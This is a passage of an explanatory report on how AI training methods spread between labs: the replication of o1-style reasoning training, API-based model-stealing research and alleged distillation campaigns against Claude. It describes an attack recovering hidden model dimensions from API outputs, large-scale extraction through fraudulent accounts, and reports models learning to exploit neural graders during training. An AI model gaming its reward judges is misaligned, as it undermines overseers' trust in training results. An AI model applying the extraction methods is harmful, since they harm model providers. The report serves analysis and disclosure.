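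One argument that leaks matter is based on how fast algorithms improve. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms make computing power go about three times as far each year. At that rate, two years of secret progress would be worth about ten times as much compute, and four years about a hundred times. US export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods could cancel them out. The labs had stopped publishing their main advances by the time Aschenbrenner wrote, and he expected the leading American labs to pull years ahead if they could keep those advances secret. Without better security, he predicted, these labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

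Aschenbrenner believed that labs could protect these secrets, because probably only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which stay ahead even though an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage. But in April 2024 Jane Street sued a competitor, Millennium, over a valuable strategy that it said two departing traders had taken with them. The companies settled that December. Many trading firms also rely on long non-compete clauses, which labs in California can't use.

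Others doubt that the labs have much worth stealing. Hotz said on *Latent Space* that companies are secretive when what they're hiding is "not that cool". Shlegeris, writing two years after Aschenbrenner, also thinks the labs have little "secret sauce", and points out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But Shlegeris adds that open-weight developers probably distilled a good deal from stronger models. Their methods could therefore be further behind than their test scores are.

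The two sides differ mainly over how long a secret lasts. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a 2.5-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much compute, and a two-year lead to having ten times as much. Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months doesn't measure how long rivals take to copy a method, so it can't settle the matter. But the secrets around GPT-4 and o1 didn't last long, which is evidence against the idea that American labs would be years ahead by default.

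Better security might still slow a competitor down, but only if the competitor relies on leaks. One that catches up quickly may have had help from a leak or may have found the method itself, and its test scores would look the same either way. No public evidence shows that a leaked recipe was behind any leading Chinese model, but successful espionage would leave little public evidence.

Shlegeris also expects the value of inside knowledge to change. If one lab's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, the lab would have less reason to release its best models promptly, and gossip might stop spreading. By then, two months of progress could include far more discoveries than it does today.

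## Reasoning models: reaching a method that OpenAI did not publish

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and released an early version, o1-preview. It published no paper on how it had trained the model. Ten weeks later DeepSeek had a model that beat o1-preview at competition mathematics, and in January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each described a training method that gave results close to o1's.

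### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the blog post that introduced o1, described the method in general terms. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write out its reasoning at length, known as a chain of thought, before it answered. During training the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the first one failed.

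The post also had two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One showed accuracy rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the model used more compute on each answer. Each doubling of compute raised accuracy by a roughly similar amount, but the compute axes, which were logarithmic, had no numbers on them. On the 2024 exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12%.

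OpenAI did not say how it rewarded o1, which problems it trained on, how big the model was or how much compute the training took. It also hid o1's working from users and showed them a summary instead. In its post, OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the working for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unpolished, and that it did not want users to see unpolished text. It also cited "competitive advantage". A rival with the full working could have trained its own model on it.

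Rivals therefore had proof that the approach worked and a rough idea of the method, but no recipe.

### The public groundwork

Most of the ingredients of OpenAI's method were already public. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding "let's think step by step" to a question raised a model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialized extension of this trick.

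STaR (2022) went a step further by training a model on the reasoning in its own successful attempts. But the model learned only by imitating those attempts and made no direct use of its failures.

Other researchers tried to grade each step of a solution with a second model, called a *process reward model*, so that training or search could favor solutions with sound steps. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and released the data.

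In August 2024, a month before o1, Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind published a study of how to use test-time compute. They found that the best method depends on how hard the problem is. By choosing the method to suit the problem, they matched the results of simple repeated sampling with about a quarter of the compute.

DeepSeek had also published a reinforcement learning algorithm for mathematics in February 2024, in a paper on a small model called DeepSeekMath. In the summer of 2024, a well-read researcher could have listed every major component of R1, but the list would also have included several methods that R1 did not need. No published work showed which methods on the list would still work in a very large training run.

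### Who followed, and when

| Date | Model | Developer | Weeks after o1-preview | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek (China) | 10 | Chatbot with visible working |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba (China) | 11 | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google (US) | 14 | Experimental model with visible working |
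| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 19 | Weights and paper |
| 22 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | 19 | Paper |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | 24 | Commercial product |

DeepSeek (2024) said that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on mathematics, and included its own chart of scores rising as the model's working got longer. R1-Lite scored 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article. It was weaker outside mathematics and coding. The release surprised one forum user, who had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind (*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, posted the same day).

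Alibaba's QwQ followed a week later. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired by" o1. QwQ had 32.5 billion parameters, and anyone could download a compressed version of about 20 gigabytes.

The table measures the lag from a product launch, so the true method lag is longer. OpenAI's Q* project existed by November 2023, at least a year before DeepSeek's first version. Release dates can also make a follower look slower than it was. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five months later. If the claim is right, Anthropic spent most of the 24 weeks in the table making a product. It also had earlier work to build on, because its Claude models were writing some hidden working before o1 came out, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*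 notes.

Later reasoning models were not always better. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 scores 141, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139, and the January 2025 version of Google's Flash Thinking, released a day after R1, scores 134, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)*.

### DeepSeek's group scoring

DeepSeek trained R1 with the algorithm from the DeepSeekMath paper, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepSeek-R1*. It compares several answers to the same problem with one another:

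1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. For R1 there were 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward.
3. The program works out each answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the others. It treats every word of an answer alike, including the working.

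If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers, only one of them correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
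| 384 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training strongly reinforces the one correct answer. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that their model can solve some of the time.

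Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. The first, called clipping, limits how much one batch of answers can shift the probability of any answer. The second penalizes the model for differing too much from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The usual algorithm before this, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished answer. This network is often as big as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The prediction is also hard to make when the only reward comes at the end of a very long answer, because the model may still find and correct a mistake. GRPO instead compares each answer with the others in its group, so it needs no second network.

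DeepSeek used simple rewards. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For code, a program ran the model's solution on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its working between two markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws during long training runs and earn high scores for bad answers.

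### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first applied this to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3, without showing it any worked examples. The result was R1-Zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 steps and became common after step 8,000.

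It is debatable how much of this came from reinforcement learning. V3's pretraining text included a good deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and the later training may have strengthened patterns it had already learned.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its working, and it was poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, again starting from V3-Base:

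1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable working. DeepSeek made these by taking correct answers from R1-Zero and having people and V3 rewrite them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more problems, kept about 600,000 correct answers, added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
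4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of tasks. For general questions the rewards came from neural networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit them.

R1's extra training stages did little for mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about two points more than R1-Zero, and it did worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). But on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%. Most of R1's complicated recipe was for making a good product. Its reasoning ability came from group scoring with an answer checker, a method that can be described on one page.

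DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, assuming it rented its chips at $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, training R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. The figure leaves out V3's pretraining, failed experiments, salaries and trial runs on a smaller model. V3's own training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip, so the reasoning training added about 5%. A company that already had a good base model could afford to try the method, which is a large part of why so many followers appeared within months. By contrast, a lab that wanted a large mixture-of-experts model had to train one from the beginning.

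### Settings that the first paper left out

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone use them commercially, but the accompanying paper left out most of the training settings. DeepSeek published those in a longer version later that year. Guo and colleagues set one of them, the clipping limit, to 10, while 0.2 is a common choice in PPO. They report that a lower limit stops many words from contributing to training and makes the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable.

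The longer version also revealed that DeepSeek had first tried the method on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and that neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Reinforcement learning worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A lab that tested the idea only on a small model could easily have concluded that it didn't work.

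The model size needed depends on the task, however. By the end of January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had released TinyZero, a small reproduction of R1-Zero. For about $30 of computing, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. These puzzles are far easier than AIME problems, so a small model could solve some of them by chance and learn from those successes.

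### Guesses that went wrong

Before R1, outsiders had only OpenAI's description of o1, and many thought o1 was more complicated than it probably was. They usually compared it to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible moves and uses the results to decide which ones to explore further. *OpenAI o1*, an online primer, suggested that o1 generated "search traces" that could improve later versions, much as AlphaGo's searches had improved its network.

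This was a reasonable guess. The o1 team included Lightman, who had led the work on grading individual steps, and Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that search ahead. The Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. OpenAI also mentioned in its post that a learned scoring function had helped pick the best of 1,000 answers.

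Several replication projects used tree search. Marco-o1, which a different team at Alibaba released in November 2024, used it to explore possible lines of reasoning. Microsoft's rStar-Math, published in January 2025, combined it with a model that graded steps.

DeepSeek had tried both ideas and given up on them. With step grading, the lab found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a particular step was right. Human graders were too slow and automatic ones unreliable, and the model learned to exploit the grader. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of Go, where a position has at most a few hundred legal moves. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could expand, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a network that could judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek could not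 train a good enough one.

Guo and colleagues say that these failures do not prove the methods useless. Step graders were good at picking the best of several finished answers, and tree search could improve a trained model's answers. Microsoft's rStar-Math results support this. It used tree search and step grading to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition problems from 59% to 90%.

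Some outsiders probably did read OpenAI's post correctly. *o1 a technical primer*, written before R1 came out, argued that o1 used no explicit search. Instead, reinforcement learning had taught the model to search within its own reasoning, by trying an approach, recognizing that it had failed and going back. OpenAI has never published the algorithm, so nobody outside can be sure. But R1 nearly matched o1 without a search program or a step grader, which makes this explanation more likely.

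### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot's paper, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), appeared two days after R1's release, too soon for either company to have copied the other's report. Both companies rewarded their models for correct final answers and did not use tree search, step grading or a network to predict rewards.

The Moonshot team had a good argument against scoring unfinished solutions. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a problem but then notices it and finds the answer, a network that scores the half-finished solution would give it a low score, and the model would learn to avoid such mistakes. But a model that never makes mistakes in training does not learn how to recover from them. Rewarding only the final answer lets the model make mistakes and practice correcting them.

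Like DeepSeek, Moonshot subtracted the group's average reward, but it did not divide by the standard deviation, so the four answers to 17 × 24 would have advantages of +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Moonshot also discouraged needlessly long answers. Within each group, the shortest correct answer earned a bonus and the longest lost some of its reward. Wrong answers never earned a bonus for being short.

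| Test | o1 (December 2024 version) | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten | 96.6% | 96.3% | 94% |

The two Chinese models were nearly as good as o1 on problems with answers that a program can check. R1 was further behind on other tests. It scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while o1 scored 47.0%. On a test of editing code in several languages, R1 scored 53.3% and o1 scored 61.7%. DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the testing conditions may have differed.

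The two companies arrived at very similar methods, which suggests that the method was not hard to find once a lab knew roughly what to look for. They did not work entirely independently, though, because both had seen o1, and Moonshot had been able to read R1-Lite's reasoning since November.

### Spending more compute on an answer

Besides describing its use of reinforcement learning, OpenAI announced that a finished model does better when it uses more compute on each answer. This second idea could spread separately because some ways of using it need no new training.

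The easiest way is to ask the same question many times. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The next step is to pick out the correct answer. For a question with a short answer, a program can take the most common result. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model chose from 1,000 attempts.

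Voting does not work for computer programs, because two programs are rarely identical, but they can be tested automatically. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could submit 50 solutions to each problem. The system wrote many more and used tests and a scoring model to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points. Submitting solutions at random would have scored 156. When the system was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold. The model could already write solutions good enough for a gold medal, but the system had difficulty identifying them.

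Repeated sampling had been public since 2022, when Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google described majority voting. Longer reasoning was the newer idea, and its advantage over voting is that the model can use information from a failed attempt. The model can also stop early. R1 writes less for easy problems than for hard ones, although it sometimes continues long after reaching the answer. When Google released its first reasoning model, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, reported promising results from giving the model more time, according to Maginative's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*.

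At the end of January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, showed how little others needed to get this effect. For their model, called s1, they collected 1,000 difficult questions with working written by Google's Flash Thinking model. They fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on these, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. To make s1 think longer when it tried to finish its working, their program replaced the end marker with the word "Wait". The model then often checked its work and corrected a mistake. The technique raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

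s1 showed that a university group could build a reasoning model as good as o1-preview at mathematics without doing any reinforcement learning of its own. But the team had not rediscovered OpenAI's training method. They took an Alibaba model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and trained it to imitate reasoning generated by a Google model. Adding more "Waits" also eventually stopped helping, because the model began to repeat itself.

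Test-time compute, unlike other algorithmic ideas, adds to the cost of every answer. A model that writes ten times as much reasoning costs roughly ten times as much to run. Du and colleagues at Moonshot therefore also used their long-reasoning model to train a version that answers briefly. It scored 60.8% on AIME, far above GPT-4o, while writing much less than the long-reasoning model. Such savings matter especially to followers with few chips.

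### From novelty to standard practice

After R1's release in January 2025, other labs no longer had to guess at the method. Alibaba released the finished version of QwQ-32B about six weeks later, on 5 March. Willison (2025) reported in *QwQ-32B* Alibaba's claim that reinforcement learning had brought the model level with R1, which has about 20 times as many total parameters. In May, Alibaba researchers applied the approach to long documents in *QwenLong-L1* (2025).

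By 2026, reinforcement learning with checkable answers was an ordinary part of building a large model. Microsoft AI (2026) used it for MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained from scratch without distilling any other company's model. MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, and scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. Microsoft reported that the model's performance kept rising with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, the same pattern OpenAI had shown in 2024. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft published a detailed technical report.

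DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, was also still in use two and a half years after the DeepSeekMath paper. In September 2026, *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* used it with a right-or-wrong reward to train a model on documents of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Frontier labs still keep their own versions of the method private. Buck Shlegeris wrote in 2026 that he wanted to know more about how they train their best reasoning models, particularly whether training on final answers also changes what the models write in their reasoning.

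### Did it help to know that it was possible?

Epoch AI's newsletter calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Runners had tried for years to run a mile in under four minutes, and soon after Roger Bannister did it in 1954, others did too. Similarly, a lab that sees a rival succeed knows that the problem can be solved and puts more people and chips on it.

The newsletter's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won a scientific contest by a wide margin in late 2020. DeepMind at first described the design only in outline. A small academic team led from the University of Washington used that outline to build its own program, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. DeepMind's full paper and the RoseTTAFold paper both came out on 15 July 2021. RoseTTAFold was clearly worse, scoring about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real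 ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. However, Epoch estimates it used about half the training compute.

The groups that tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and those that tried to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model all had a demonstration and an outline of the method but not the details, and both efforts produced something working within months. The reasoning labs got closer to the original, probably because the method was simpler. AlphaFold 2 depended on many specialized design choices, and a version that missed some of them was less accurate. To build a reasoning model, a lab with a strong base model needed a way to check answers, a large supply of problems and the patience to keep training.

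The effect of the demonstration can't be separated from that of the outline in either case. OpenAI told its rivals both that o1 worked and that it had used reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, which ruled out many alternatives. The charts may have been the most useful part, because they gave a reason to keep going to any lab whose model had improved a little after a short training run.

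The dates suggest that the announcement of o1-preview made a difference. STaR had been public since 2022, and Reuters had reported on Q* in November 2023. No other lab released a comparable reasoning model in the next ten months, but five did in the 24 weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek is the strongest example. It had published its algorithm by February 2024, and by May it had DeepSeek-V2, one of the models on which it later found that the method worked. But it did not show a reasoning model until ten weeks after o1-preview.

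But ten weeks is a short time to develop a new kind of model from nothing, so DeepSeek had very likely begun before September. DeepSeek does not say when it ran its early, failed experiments. If they came before o1, the announcement may have persuaded the company to try again with larger models; otherwise, it went from failure to a public chatbot in under ten weeks. Other labs were working toward the same goal, and base models were getting better throughout 2024, which made reinforcement learning more likely to succeed whoever tried it. With this much work already under way, OpenAI's announcement more plausibly saved its rivals some months than several years.

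## What a released product gives away

A company that sells access to an AI model usually ends up selling it to competitors too. They can study the model for clues to how the company built it, or train their own models on its answers. Studying the model reveals little beyond rough measurements of it, but training on its answers can give competitors' models much of its ability.

### Speed, price and length limits

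Patel and Wong concluded from GPT-4's speed that it used only some of its parameters at a time. Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to OpenAI's "mini" models, which run so fast that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. But a provider can also speed up a model by serving fewer people on each chip, or by having a small model draft the text. Price helps separate these explanations, since serving fewer people per chip makes each answer more expensive to produce, but outsiders don't know the provider's profit margin, which could be negative.

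OpenAI charges developers for the hidden tokens a reasoning model generates as it works on a problem, so they can see how long the reasoning was even though they can't read it.

The length of text a model accepts is another clue. A window of a million tokens is almost 500 times as long as LLaMA's was, and ordinary attention would need about 240,000 times as many scores. A lab that offers such a window must have found a way to handle this, perhaps by changing the attention mechanism or just by using more chips. Google doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's price per input token for prompts over 200,000 tokens, which suggests that long texts still cost Google more to process, but a rival would learn little about the design from that.

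### Measuring a hidden model's width

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the exact width of several commercial models from the models' answers alone. Width is the number of entries in the vector that represents each token, which was 512 in the standard transformer of 2017.

The idea depends on a transformer's last step. The model multiplies its final vector, g, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

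s = Wg

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the model computes their scores from g, which has only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary freely. If g had a width of two, meaning it held just two numbers, every list of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two lists. Anyone who had collected two lists that weren't multiples of each other could then build all the others from them. In a real model, new lists stop adding information once their number reaches the width, so counting the lists up to that point reveals the width. When the team tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047.

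Commercial services did not give customers every token's score, but some showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Customers could combine these features to reconstruct the remaining scores. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), apart from a change of coordinates that no outsider can undo. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and the team estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000.

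Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI. The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting its models' weights, and deleted the data afterward. They also warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The final matrix is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, it has about 262 million numbers (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the 65 billion parameters. The width helps in guessing a model's size, because each layer of an ordinary dense transformer has roughly 12 times the square of the width in parameters, or about 0.8 billion for a width of 8,192. But an outsider would still have to guess the number of layers, and the formula fails for a mixture-of-experts model. The width also gives no information about the training text or the reinforcement learning, which a follower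 would most want to know about.

### Training on another model's answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean at Google named distillation in 2015. In their version, a small "student" model learns to match all of a larger "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives "sofa" 60%, "couch" 35% and "banana" almost nothing, the student learns that "couch" would also have been a good answer. A company's competitors usually see only the text its model produces, so they learn less from each answer. Most people also call training on this text alone "distillation", though Epoch AI considers that inaccurate.

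To distill a released model, the follower writes prompts that cover the skill it wants and collects the model's answers. It discards any it can tell are wrong, then fine-tunes its own model to predict the rest token by token. This is cheap because another company has already paid to find the good answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers while learning to reason by trial and error, whereas a follower can start with successful ones. Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had pretrained V3, R1's base model, on about 3,700 times as many tokens.

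DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the distilled models' scores on AIME, on a set of easier competition problems called MATH, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
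| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1 with about a twentieth of its total parameters. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

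Small models probably keep narrow skills better than broad ones because a narrow skill reuses the same few techniques, and a set of distilled answers can show each technique thousands of times. Science questions also require facts, which take up room in the weights, and the student can't learn a fact that never appears in the teacher's answers. OpenAI's mini models often do worse than its full-size ones on questions that require recalling knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

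How much compute distillation saves therefore depends on the test. By Epoch AI's reckoning, the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute for their GPQA scores than ordinary models would have, and for MATH the saving was a factor of a hundred or more. For broad ability the evidence is weaker:

- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it can't account for more than that sixfold saving.
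- People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model is clearly worse on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had about a third.

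### Who has accused whom

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation to Congress in February 2026. The same month, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its reasoning.

The most detailed accusations came from Anthropic on 23 February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

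| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

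If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips. The announcement also does not show how much the answers improved anyone's model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, far more than R1's student models needed. If its exchanges were the same length, DeepSeek would have obtained little more than 1 billion. Even that amount could help a good deal, since the Stanford-led s1 project needed only 1,000 examples.

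In September, Anthropic reported larger distillation campaigns against Claude by seven China-based labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported for all three companies in February.

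Some independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. It also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. American academics have done it too, including in prominent early research on reasoning that built on Gemini, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

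### Washington and Beijing respond

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, endorsed the accusations in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

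The agencies' advisory lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 came out and seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but DeepSeek can't have used Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 to train the original R1. It could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list and came out before R1.

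China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation claims groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In the longer version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek had said that the answers from OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and that it had not added them on purpose. That explanation does not cover later training.

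American action has so far been limited. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The list restricts exports to the firms named on it, and Zhipu was already there for other reasons. In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Also in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted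 from American models. They recommended penalties for illicit extraction and more sharing of information about threats.

### What the defenses cost users

A model's reasoning is the most valuable text to copy because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1, and Anthropic usually shows a summary of Claude's. As a result, honest users can't check the full reasoning to find where a model went wrong.

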